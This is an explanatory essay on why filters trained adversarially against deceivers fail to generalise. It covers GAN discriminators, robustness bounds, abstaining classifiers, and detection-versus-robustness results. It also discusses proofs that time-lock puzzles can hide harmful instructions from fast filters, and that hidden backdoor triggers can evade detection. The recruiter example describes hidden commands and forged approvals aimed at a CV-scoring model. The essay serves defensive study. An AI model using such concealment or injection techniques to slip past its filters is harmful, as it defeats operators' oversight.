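Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, examined a detector trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 fakes from a single GAN. It accepted about 99% of real images. It caught roughly 60% of the fakes from two other GANs, but only 3% to 5% of those from the image generator DALL-E and two diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. Its overall accuracy on these last three generators was close to 50% because it labelled nearly every image, real or fake, as real.

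Ojha and colleagues propose that the detector missed diffusion images because they lack a repeated fine-grained pattern found in GAN images. The detector could do well in training by looking for that pattern, so it learned very little about photographs. Its "real" category became what they call a sink class, holding anything without the pattern. A message filter that failed this way would pass every unfamiliar attack.

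They got much better results by using features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions, without training those features to detect fakes. They gave each new image the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. This raised accuracy on the unseen diffusion models and DALL-E by about 26 percentage points.

Newer detectors have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *UniGADD* (2026) left each image generator out of training in turn and reached 85.5% accuracy on those generators, compared with 73.6% for Ojha and colleagues' method. Every method it compared still did worse on unseen generators than on familiar ones. *R²BD* (2026) also found large drops in performance when detectors trained on one type of generator were tested on another. All these detectors learned from fixed collections of fakes, so the results show how discriminators extrapolate but not whether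 training against an adapting opponent would help.

### When the deceiver copies perfectly

If the deceiver matches the honest source exactly, then q = p and the formula gives D = p/(2p), which is one half for every message either source sends. In the example, the deceiver would send plain job histories 60% of the time and glowing references 40% of the time, and the filter could do no better than chance. V would fall from about −0.62, its value for the table above, to −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest value V can take with the best discriminator, and that the generator reaches it only by copying the honest source exactly.

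They also prove that training reaches this point if both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator is optimal at every step, and the generator improves in small enough steps. A developer who trained under those conditions and deployed the final discriminator would have a useless filter. It might also lose what it learned earlier in training because, as *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) points out, a discriminator facing a perfect generator does not need to keep any meaningful representation of its input.

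Real training does not meet the conditions. Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, write that the assumption that the discriminator is optimal is "essentially never true in practice". This makes complete collapse less likely, but also means a real filter usually performs worse than the best possible one.

### When the label is "misleading"

A deceiver that sends the same messages as honest people, in the same proportions, may no longer be deceiving anyone. The GAN label records who produced a message, but a filter should detect whether the message misleads. Let p now be the distribution of accurate messages and q the distribution of misleading ones. The best score is still p/(p + q), but the deceiver can no longer choose q freely, because it gains nothing by sending accurate messages.

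Suppose every candidate claims to have a degree. Of those who have one, 80% can supply a certificate that the university's register confirms. The liars would like to match that rate, but only 10% of them can get a false entry into the register. The filter's best score is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, for a candidate with a confirmed certificate and 0.2/1.1, or 0.18, for one without. If the filter blocks everyone without a confirmed certificate, it catches 90% of the liars and wrongly blocks 20% of the honest candidates.

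No filter with the same information can have a larger gap between those two rates. The gap is the sum of q − p over the kinds of message the filter blocks, so it is largest when the filter blocks exactly the kinds that liars send more often than honest people. Here it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If liars could get a confirmed certificate half the time, the gap would shrink to 0.3, and at 80% it would be zero.

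The filter must also be able to see the difference. If it reads only the CV and cannot consult the register, it finds the same claim in every application and the gap is zero, even though a single database query would be half the work of telling the candidates apart. Davidson's asymmetric persuasion, which works better for truths than for falsehoods, would supply a difference visible in the text. Prover-verifier games, which train a checker on whether answers are correct, also rely on a difference between honest and dishonest arguments that the checker can detect.

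Changing the label does not help with the forged approval. A forged approval is misleading, but if no misleading message in training contained one, q is still zero for messages that do.

### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator's size limits what it can detect. If a generator only repeats a fixed random sample of about N/ε² items from the real source (ignoring logarithmic factors), a discriminator with N parameters cannot separate the generator from the full source by more than a small margin ε.

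The proof uses the fact that a network of a given size can run only a limited number of substantially different tests. With a large enough sample, every test gives nearly the same average on the sample as on the whole source. Showing the discriminator more real examples does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

For a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, the number is about 100 million items, so the theorem does not imply that a modern filter would overlook a deceiver with only ten tricks. Arora and Zhang looked for the effect in practice in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017). The variety of generated images grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. With the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images had at least an even chance of containing duplicates. If all images were equally likely, that would mean the generator could make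 at most about 115,000 different ones.

So a deceiver can win the game without exploring much of what it could send, and it has little reason to vary its messages. This fits the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in their attacks. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) offers a partial answer by showing that discriminators designed for a particular class of generator can detect missing variety. Its examples include mixtures of bell curves and invertible neural networks, but a language model that writes manipulative messages is much harder to describe mathematically.

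### Forgetting and cycling

Suppose the recruiter's filter now catches every hidden command, so the deceiver stops using them and splits its CVs equally between plain job histories and glowing references. Neither honest applicants nor the deceiver now send hidden commands, so the best score for a CV containing one changes from 0 to undefined. Training no longer rewards the filter for blocking these CVs, and it may lose the ability to do so.

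*Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) describes a small GAN whose real data were eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. At step 3,500, the discriminator accepted as real the fakes that the generator had made at step 3,000. The generator's output kept moving around the circle and never settled.

An even simpler case shows why, with zero as the only real value and a single fake to its right on the number line. For the small networks that Thanh-Tung and Tran analyse, the best discriminator's score keeps rising the further left a point lies. A fake far to the left would therefore score higher than the real value, so the generator moves its fake there. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the cycle repeats in the opposite direction.

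Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, measured more directly how much a discriminator forgets. They saved batches of fake handwritten digits from successive stages of a generator's training, then trained a single new discriminator on each batch in turn. After each new batch, its accuracy on the previous one fell steeply. This probably exaggerates the effect, because they trained the discriminator fully on each batch before moving on, unlike in ordinary GAN training.

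Thanh-Tung and Tran identify two causes of forgetting. Each update uses only the latest fakes, and what the discriminator learns from them may not help it catch earlier ones. The second cause matters for general scepticism because, if deceptions had much in common, practice against one trick would help the filter remember how to catch the others. Developers could therefore treat rapid forgetting as a warning that their filter has learned to catch each trick separately.

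Cycling can also happen without forgetting, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to another. Arora and colleagues note that a GAN can have the same structure, so that whatever fixed strategies the two networks use, at least one could do better by switching.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied such cycles in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They had a language model write and revise the programs. On average, a program optimised against a single human-written opponent beat or tied with only 27.9% of 294 human-written programs. In longer runs, each new program had to defeat earlier champions. When new programs faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

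The programs also became better against human-written opponents they had not trained on. This is encouraging for generalisation, but the improvement appeared even when each program trained against only the latest champion, so training against many earlier champions can't be the whole explanation. Core War also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a filter for manipulative messages can't count on either.

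### Keeping old opponents

The most common remedy for forgetting is to continue training on old fakes. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) drew half of the fake images in each batch from a store of earlier ones. They reasoned that anything the generator had ever produced was still a fake. Most old lies likewise remain examples of deception.

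In the recruiter's example, the filter would train on an equal mix of the deceiver's old and new CVs:

| Kind of CV | Best score, new deceiver only | Best score, old and new together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain job history | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Glowing reference | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hidden command | undefined | 0 |
| Forged approval | undefined | undefined |

The old CVs restore the verdict on hidden commands. They do nothing for forged approvals, because the deceiver never wrote any.

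In the number-line case, Thanh-Tung and Tran found that a single old fake on the other side of zero was enough to remove most of the swinging and for the real value to get the highest score. They warn that for complex data, the number of stored examples needed to represent a past opponent grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Old text messages take little disk space, but each one included in a batch takes the place of a new one.

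Liang and colleagues estimate how much each of the discriminator's parameters mattered for recognising earlier fakes, then penalise changes to the important ones, so they don't need to store examples. This reduced forgetting but did not stop it. The penalty can also preserve the mistakes of an early, poor discriminator, so they let the influence of older stages fade.

Another approach is to make the discriminator learn more about real data, since that knowledge remains useful however the fakes change. Thanh-Tung and Tran tested penalties that smooth the discriminator's scores so that they peak at each real example and fall gradually around it. On handwritten digits, a discriminator with one such penalty kept rejecting old fakes, while the scores from an ordinary one varied almost at random.

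### Training against many at once

A developer can also train against several opponents together. Arora and colleagues combined five generators with five discriminators, and the resulting images scored 7.72 on a standard measure of quality and variety, compared with 7.16 for a single pair and 7.34 for a single pair with about five times as many parameters. However, the score measures the generators' performance, and Arora and colleagues did not test the discriminators as detectors. Their theorem for mixtures guarantees an approximately stable outcome, but in that outcome the generators win and the discriminator outputs one half for every input, which makes it useless as a filter.

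Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested the filter's side more directly in *Where Detectors Fail*. They used a detector's mistakes to steer an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, towards fakes that the detector took for real, with a penalty to keep the images realistic. They then retrained the detector on these fakes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real images and on fakes) rose from 63.5% to 78.1% across seven benchmarks that include many unfamiliar generators.

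On five of those benchmarks, adding ordinary images made by the same generator from the same prompts improved the detector by 4.6 points, while adding the steered images improved it by 13.1, so most of the benefit came from the opponent rather than from extra data. Two more rounds against the improved detector added only 1.3 and 0.7 points. Replacing some of the steered images with the same number from two other generators raised the seven-benchmark average to 80.2%.

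The results behind the averages vary widely. Against DALL-E 3, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 90.2%. Against DALL-E 2, Adobe's Firefly and an older GAN called BigGAN, the detector started at about 50% and ended slightly lower. Cao, Tu and colleagues did much better with a detector built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and trained on a different set of images. It scored 82% on DALL-E 2 before training on steered fakes and 94.6% afterwards. The two detectors differ in more than one respect, but the comparison suggests that what a detector has learned before training against an opponent strongly affects how well that training generalizes.

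## What can be proved about unforeseen attacks

Neither source in the training game ever sends a forged approval, so the game does not determine how the filter scores one. A proof about such messages needs an extra assumption that either connects them to the filter's training or limits what the attacker can do. Most of the theorems below come from work on images or abstract inputs, so how useful they are to the developer of a sceptical filter depends on whether their assumptions also fit messages.

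### How much robustness a new attack can cost

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) consider a defender who trains a model against one attack (the source) and later faces a broader one (the target). They prove that the defender loses little robustness if the target attack can change the model's features only slightly. Features are the numbers a model computes from an input before its last step turns them into a verdict.

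They describe an attack by listing, for each original input x, the set of versions the attacker may put in its place. For a malicious CV, the source set S(x) might contain every rewording of its hidden command. The target set T(x) would contain all of those and also versions that use a forged approval. Let L_S be the model's average loss when the attacker always picks the worst version in S(x), and L_T the same for T(x). The *variation* V(h, T) measures how far the attacker can move the features h. For each input, take the two versions in T(x) whose features are furthest apart, measure the distance, and average over all inputs. Then

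L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the model's output can change as its features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes.

To prove the inequality, take the worst version of an input x in S(x) and the worst in T(x). Both lie in T(x) because the target set includes the source set, so their features are no further apart than those of the two most distant versions in T(x). Their outputs differ by at most σ times the distance between their features, and their losses differ by at most ρ times the difference between their outputs. Averaging over inputs gives the inequality.

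Suppose ρ and σ are both 1 and the loss runs from 0 to 1. A filter with a loss of 0.10 on the source attack and a variation of 0.05 across the target will have a loss of at most 0.15 on the target. If the variation is 2, the upper bound is 2.10, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

V(h, T) depends on the target attack, which the defender doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that there is an "expansion function" which converts the variation across the source into a limit on the variation across the target. If one exists, the defender can limit the unknown variation by reducing the known one. They prove that it exists when both attacks move the input by a limited distance and the features are a linear function of the input that is not vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others. They also show that it can fail to exist when the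 source attack changes nothing, because every model then has zero variation across the source, whatever the target attack does to the features.

The recruiter's filter could easily have the same problem. It might give every rewording of the hidden command the same features and give the forged approval completely different ones. Its variation would then be zero across the source and large across the target, so no expansion function could cover it. The theorem reduces the question of whether the filter generalises to whether its features are similar for a forged approval and a hidden command, which is easier to investigate but still has to be checked.

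Low variation is also not useful by itself. A filter that ignores its input has no variation and does no worse on new attacks than on the source attack, but it isn't robust to either. The paper's training method, *variation regularization*, therefore keeps the ordinary loss on attacked examples and adds a penalty proportional to the largest feature distance between two versions of the same input that the source attack can produce.

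The experiments used image classifiers. The table compares one network design, ResNet-18, trained with and without the penalty on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNette (larger ones, also in ten classes). In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model still labelled it correctly under the training attack and four others, which included larger pixel changes, recolouring and slight bending.

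| Images and training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limited total change | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, limited change per pixel | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| ImageNette, limited total change | 88.9% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 83.1% | 0.0% → 6.8% |
| ImageNette, limited change per pixel | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 25.7% → 31.8% |

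The penalty clearly helped against attacks that were not in training. In the first row, accuracy against bent images alone rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. But a model that is right about one image in eight under attack is still a weak defence, and the penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. For a filter, the equivalent drawback would be more mistakes on ordinary messages.

Training on larger changes improved accuracy about as much as adding the penalty did. Dai and colleagues also tried the penalty with a method that trains on any change within a set distance, as determined by a measure of perceived similarity. At the smaller of two training distances, the penalty raised accuracy against four types of attack from 2.1% to 24.9%. At the larger distance, accuracy was already 27.8% without the penalty, which added only one percentage point.

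The paper looks for an expansion function in practice by measuring 315 saved versions of its networks for each of two training attacks. The target variation always stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. The result is encouraging, but it covers one network design and attacks that all make small changes to pixels. The paper acknowledges that its bounds can be loose and that nobody knows whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general.

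A follow-up paper, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), removes the requirement that the new attack include the old one. This suits messages better, since a deceiver who starts forging approvals may stop using hidden commands. The new bound adds up how far each attack can move the model's output scores from their values on the original input, and a term for sampling error. The sampling term is only about 0.014 with 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, but the bound still depends on how far the unknown attack can move the scores.

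The same paper reports that defences against unforeseen attacks don't reach high robustness across different attacks, and it sets a more modest goal. When a new attack appears, the defender accepts a higher loss for a fixed period while updating the model, then must return to the lower loss without losing robustness to earlier attacks. An operator of a sceptical filter who adopted this goal would plan for a period of weaker detection after each new kind of deception appears, and would try to shorten it.

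### Guarantees for a filter that can abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that a classifier will make few mistakes even when an attacker can submit any input, not only variations on some original. The guarantee requires that the classifier can abstain and that it receives a batch of new, unlabelled inputs before it decides where to abstain.

The classifier needs to abstain because some inputs are too far from anything in training to classify. It needs the batch because an attacker who finds one input it misclassifies can send thousands of near copies. Each copy looks ordinary, so a classifier that judges inputs one at a time will repeat its mistake, whereas the copies form a suspicious cluster that is visible only in the batch.

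Their algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a rule to the labelled training data. It then searches for a second rule that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees on many of the new inputs. The algorithm abstains on the inputs where the two rules disagree. It repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with the first on more than a small share of the new inputs.

In the recruiter's case, the rules "block hidden commands" and "block any text addressed to the scoring model" agree on every CV in training but not on forged approvals, so the training data don't determine which rule is right. If the batch contains enough forged approvals, Rejectron will detect the disagreement and refer them to a person, without having to choose between the rules.

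The algorithm makes few mistakes on the inputs it accepts. The true rule agrees with every training label, so it is one of the possible rivals to the first rule. If the first rule were wrong about too many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have continued. The algorithm also rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, because it never abstains on a training example, and new inputs from the same source are statistically similar to the training examples.

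With n labelled training examples and n new inputs, the theorem limits two quantities: the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the share of ordinary inputs on which it would abstain. With probability at least 1 − δ, both are at most

ε = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

This holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all the training data. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class of possible rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "block messages between a and b words long", d is 2.

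The guarantee requires a lot of data. With a simple class of rules (d = 10) and 100,000 labelled messages, ε is about 6%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 600 million labelled messages and as many new messages. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of rules, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning, where training and test data come from the same source.

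Many of the referred messages are harmless. At a referral rate of 6%, a service that receives a million ordinary messages a day might refer 60,000 of them to a person or a stronger check. The developer can choose a lower rate, but halving it roughly doubles the number of mistakes the guarantee allows.

Harmless messages of an unfamiliar kind have even less protection. For them, the limit on abstention is ε plus the total variation distance between old and new traffic, which is the largest gap between the shares of old and new messages that fall into any one category. If this distance is 0.3, the filter could abstain on up to 36% of the new traffic. If the new harmless messages are nothing like the old ones, it could abstain on all of them. For example, the security expert's CV, which harmlessly discusses attacks at length, may well end up in the queue.

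The theorem also limits mistakes as a share of all messages, so its guarantee is weak when attacks are rare. For the earlier service, with 100 attacks in a million messages, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 mistakes, so the filter could miss every attack and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee is much more useful against someone who floods the service with copies of a successful attack.

The most troublesome assumption is that the true rule belongs to a known class with a small d, because nobody has such a class for deception. If the best rule in the class mislabels even 1% of messages, no algorithm can guarantee that both mistakes and abstentions stay below about 3.5%. The guarantee also assumes that the definition of deception stays the same between training and use.

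The method may be more useful than the numbers. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, then added either capitals or thousands of near copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can abstain but judges each image separately, had an error rate of 0.8% with the capitals and 77% with the near copies. A simplified version of the new method trained a second model to tell the new batch from the training data, and abstained on whatever clearly belonged to the new batch. With a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and unnecessary abstentions low in both tests. An operator could similarly recheck each day's messages together, although the recipient would already have acted on some of them.

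### Detecting manipulation and resisting it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that noticing manipulation by small alterations isn't much easier than being immune to it, at least if computing time doesn't matter. Filters are appealing partly because noticing manipulation seems like it should be easier.

Together, the recruiter's filter and scoring model form one system that either labels a CV "interview" or "decline", or blocks it. Suppose this system labels the original CV correctly, and either blocks or correctly labels any version with up to ten words replaced. One can then use it to construct another system that never blocks anything and still gives the right label when an attacker has replaced up to five words.

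The new system first passes the altered CV to the old one. If the old system labels it, the new one uses that label. If the old system blocks it, the new one searches the versions within five words of the altered CV until it finds one that the old system labels, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, because the original CV is within five words of the altered one and the old system labels it. The label is also right, because any version the search finds is at most five words from the altered CV, and so at most ten from the original, and the old system never gives a wrong label within that distance.

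Engineers use the same principle to correct errors in data transmission. If a sender sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier that withstands five changes can be turned into a detector that withstands ten. Allowing a system to block inputs therefore doubles the number of changes it can withstand, but provides no further benefit.

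The construction is far too slow to use, because a 500-word CV and a vocabulary of 10,000 words give more than 10³¹ versions with five words replaced. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that detection could take much less computation in practice than robust classification. Tramèr replies that robust image classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data, so a very good detector would be about as surprising as a very good classifier.

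This makes the theorem a useful check on published claims. Of 14 image detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One had a reported accuracy of 75% at a certain distance, when the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. The main reason was that most of the papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. Later researchers broke many of these defences. The results are much closer when the detector and the classifier both have mathematical proofs of robustness. In one such case, the detector reached 37% and the matching classifier 39%.

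A gullible recipient remains a problem even with a sceptical filter. If a developer says a filter catches every small alteration, it is reasonable to ask why nobody can build a recipient that withstands alterations half as large. However, the result applies only to measures of distance in which going from A to C is never longer than going through B. Counting replaced words satisfies this condition, but a new family of attack may be hundreds of words away from any honest message, and the theorem does not apply at distances the detector was never meant to cover.

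### When the filter is much faster than the model

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter's speed can be a weakness. Developers want filters to be fast and cheap because a filter runs on every message.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares one to a box that nobody can open before a set time. Making a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes a long calculation that can't be shortened.

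The standard time-lock puzzle multiplies two secret prime numbers to give n, picks a starting number, and asks for the result of squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, so someone who knows the primes can divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, anyone else has to do all the squarings. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the last. Cryptographers are assuming that there is no shortcut without the primes, and most statements about cryptography rest on similar assumptions, but they have also built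 time-lock puzzles on other problems, including one that they expect to be hard for quantum computers.

Informally, the theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts. For each such source, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the ordinary ones. Each harmful prompt resembles an ordinary one but conceals a time-lock puzzle containing a harmful instruction. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. The filter doesn't have time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. A filter that blocked these prompts would therefore have to block ordinary ones about as often.

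A filter counts as "much faster" than the model if it is limited to fewer than t^c steps in sequence, where t is the number the model can perform and c is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the puzzle. If c were one half and the model could perform a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to fewer than a million. Ball and colleagues note that real filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard. Size is only a rough guide to whether the theorem applies, though, because the theorem counts sequential steps. A model that reasons at length before answering performs many more of these than a filter that classifies in a single pass.

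Adversarial training can't close this gap. A filter with unlimited time could tell the honest prompts from the harmful ones, but a fast filter can do hardly better than chance. It would learn nothing useful even from a million correctly labelled examples supplied by the deceiver, though examples would help it catch forged approvals.

Ball and colleagues also report small experiments in which many harmful requests got past existing filters. Hiding a request behind extra computation usually made it more likely to get through.

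### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that some such model exists. The proof constructs it by adding to an ordinary model a routine that looks for puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to this attack. It also explains that the constructed model almost always answers ordinary prompts exactly as the original would, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it.

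In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that the model they construct may seem contrived. They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that many considered a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The final version adds a better argument. An outside body may have to filter models whose workings it can't inspect, so its filter must work for every model, and a single counterexample is enough to show that no filter does.

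That argument is sound for a regulator, or for a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. It is weaker for a developer who trained the recipient and has no reason to think it contains a hidden puzzle-solver. Quanta Magazine's headline, that AI protections "will always have holes", goes further than the theorem. A filter in use may have holes, but showing that requires an attack that works on that filter and that model.

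The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter about as strong as the model. The usual objection to such a filter is that anyone who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then have to ask whether the filter is trustworthy. This objection is less persuasive when the filter only has to give a verdict, since a developer might trust a capable model to answer one narrow question but not to run a company's accounts. The 2025 version has theorems that cover stronger filters, including any that run in polynomial time, the usual mathematical definition of a practical algorithm. Those theorems require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key of its own, so they apply to a model that is actively working against its operator.

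The theorem covers only filters that treat the model as a closed box, so it also doesn't apply to filters that read the model's internal states. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, but access may not be enough. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, even a detector with the model's full description can't efficiently catch a hidden trigger in every kind of program.

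A filter that protects a person is in a much better position, because it has more computing power than the person does. Someone reading an email won't square a number a trillion times to decode the message.

### What remains of the hope for a cheap filter

Using a cheap filter for most messages and sending only doubtful ones to an expensive check would save money, but it would miss the prompts in the theorem because the cheap filter wouldn't flag them. Random checks would do better. If the operator sent a random 2% of all messages to a check strong enough to recognise the attack, any one attack would probably get through, but someone who sent 100 attacks would have about an 87% chance of having at least one caught. That could reveal a campaign, though it wouldn't prevent the first few successes.

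The operator could also filter the model's answers. In the main theorem, the model replies to the concealed request as it would to an open one, so an output filter might recognise a dangerous recipe without understanding the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for output filters, which holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. However, that limit concerns answers whose harm becomes apparent only after a calculation too long for the filter to run. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

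Rewriting prompts before the model receives them might destroy a concealed puzzle. The paper also has a theorem against this defense, but it applies only to rewriting that a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) could survive. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so thorough rewriting remains an option, though it may change what an honest user meant.

More computing power can also help a defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider classification tasks that a small enough learner can master, where one side's resource budget is roughly the square of the other's. They show that at least one of two things is true for every such task. Either a single attack fools all defenders with the smaller budget and passes for natural input, or a defender with the larger budget can publish a model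 that withstands all attackers with the smaller one, by answering correctly or by detecting the attack. The theorem doesn't establish which is true for a given task, so a developer can't use it to determine whether such a defence exists for recognising deception.

Their second result concerns tasks with many valid answers. They construct an artificial task, again under cryptographic assumptions, on which a defender that does extra computation after receiving each input withstands attackers that defeat every fixed, low-compute model with the same training budget. A filter's yes-or-no verdict is a different kind of problem, but the result proves that computation on the current input can sometimes achieve what training with the same budget cannot. A filter designed to use little compute on every message gives up that advantage.

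## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers have studied how protection against one attack carries over to another for longer in image recognition than in any other field. They train a classifier to name the object in a photograph that someone has tampered with, then test it on a kind of tampering that was not in its training. Unlike a filter, the classifier has to label the picture correctly and can't simply block it. But its developer faces the same question as the developer of the recruiter's filter, who wants to know whether training it on hidden commands helps it catch forged approvals.

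### Adversarial images and perturbation limits

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. Researchers usually set a perturbation limit, the largest change the attacker may make.

The table compares three changes to an example image of four grey pixels, with brightness values of 100, 120, 140 and 160 on a scale from 0 to 255. The last change shifts the image one pixel to the left and repeats the final pixel.

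| Measure | Add 4 to every pixel | Add 8 to one pixel | Slide the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (L-infinity), the largest change to any pixel | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| L2, the square root of the sum of squared changes | 8 | 8 | 34.6 |
| L1, the sum of all changes | 16 | 8 | 60 |

An L∞ limit of 4 allows only the first change, an L1 limit of 8 allows only the second, and an L2 limit of 8 allows both. None of them allows the slide, although hardly anyone would notice a full-sized photograph moving by one pixel. Each limit therefore defines its own attack family, and many harmless-looking changes fall outside all three. A photograph 224 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers, so an L2 limit of 2,400 allows each number to change by about 6.

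In adversarial training, a program finds the small change to each picture that would most increase the classifier's error, makes it, and trims the total change to fit a fixed limit. It repeats these steps, often ten times, and the classifier then trains on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The program, which stands in for the deceiver, attacks the current version of the classifier, so its attacks change as the classifier improves but stay within the same limit.

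### Practice against one attack, tests on another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained classifiers on 100 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They used 32 attacks, made up of five types at six or seven strengths each. Three types had L∞, L2 and L1 limits respectively. The fourth altered the picture in the compressed form that JPEG files use, and the fifth, "elastic", warped it. They then tested every classifier against every attack.

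Training against warping transferred poorly to other types of attack. Beyond a certain strength, training on stronger warping made classifiers more resistant to strong warping but less resistant to every other type of attack. Classifiers trained on L2 attacks were slightly less resistant to L∞ attacks than those trained on L∞ attacks, but more resistant to everything else.

A follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), added attacks that imitate fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. It also introduced a score that makes attacks of different strengths comparable. A classifier scores 100 against an attack if it is as accurate as the best classifiers trained on that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these classifiers were trained on.

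| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ (16) and L2 (4,800) together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against one kind of attack does give a good deal of protection against others. L2 training raised the average score across six attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. It helped against warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like small changes to pixels, but not against fog. The average slightly overstates how well the protection carries over, because one of the six attacks has an L1 limit and is closely related to L2. The L2-trained classifier was still only about half as accurate as classifiers trained on each attack.

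In the two L∞ rows, as the training limit rose from 4 to 32, the score against the training attack rose by 16 points and the average against the other attacks fell by more than 10. A developer who looked only at the first score would have chosen the higher limit and ended up with a worse defence against the other attacks. A filter could likewise keep improving against the deceiver it was trained on while getting worse at catching others.

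Training classifiers on ordinary distortions may sometimes work better than training them on attacks. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) found that training on random warping, waves or blotted-out patches also helped against adversarial images, whereas adversarial training made classifiers worse on naturally distorted ones. However, they set every distortion and attack to lower accuracy by only about ten points, so this is evidence about mild attacks.

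### Training against several attacks at once

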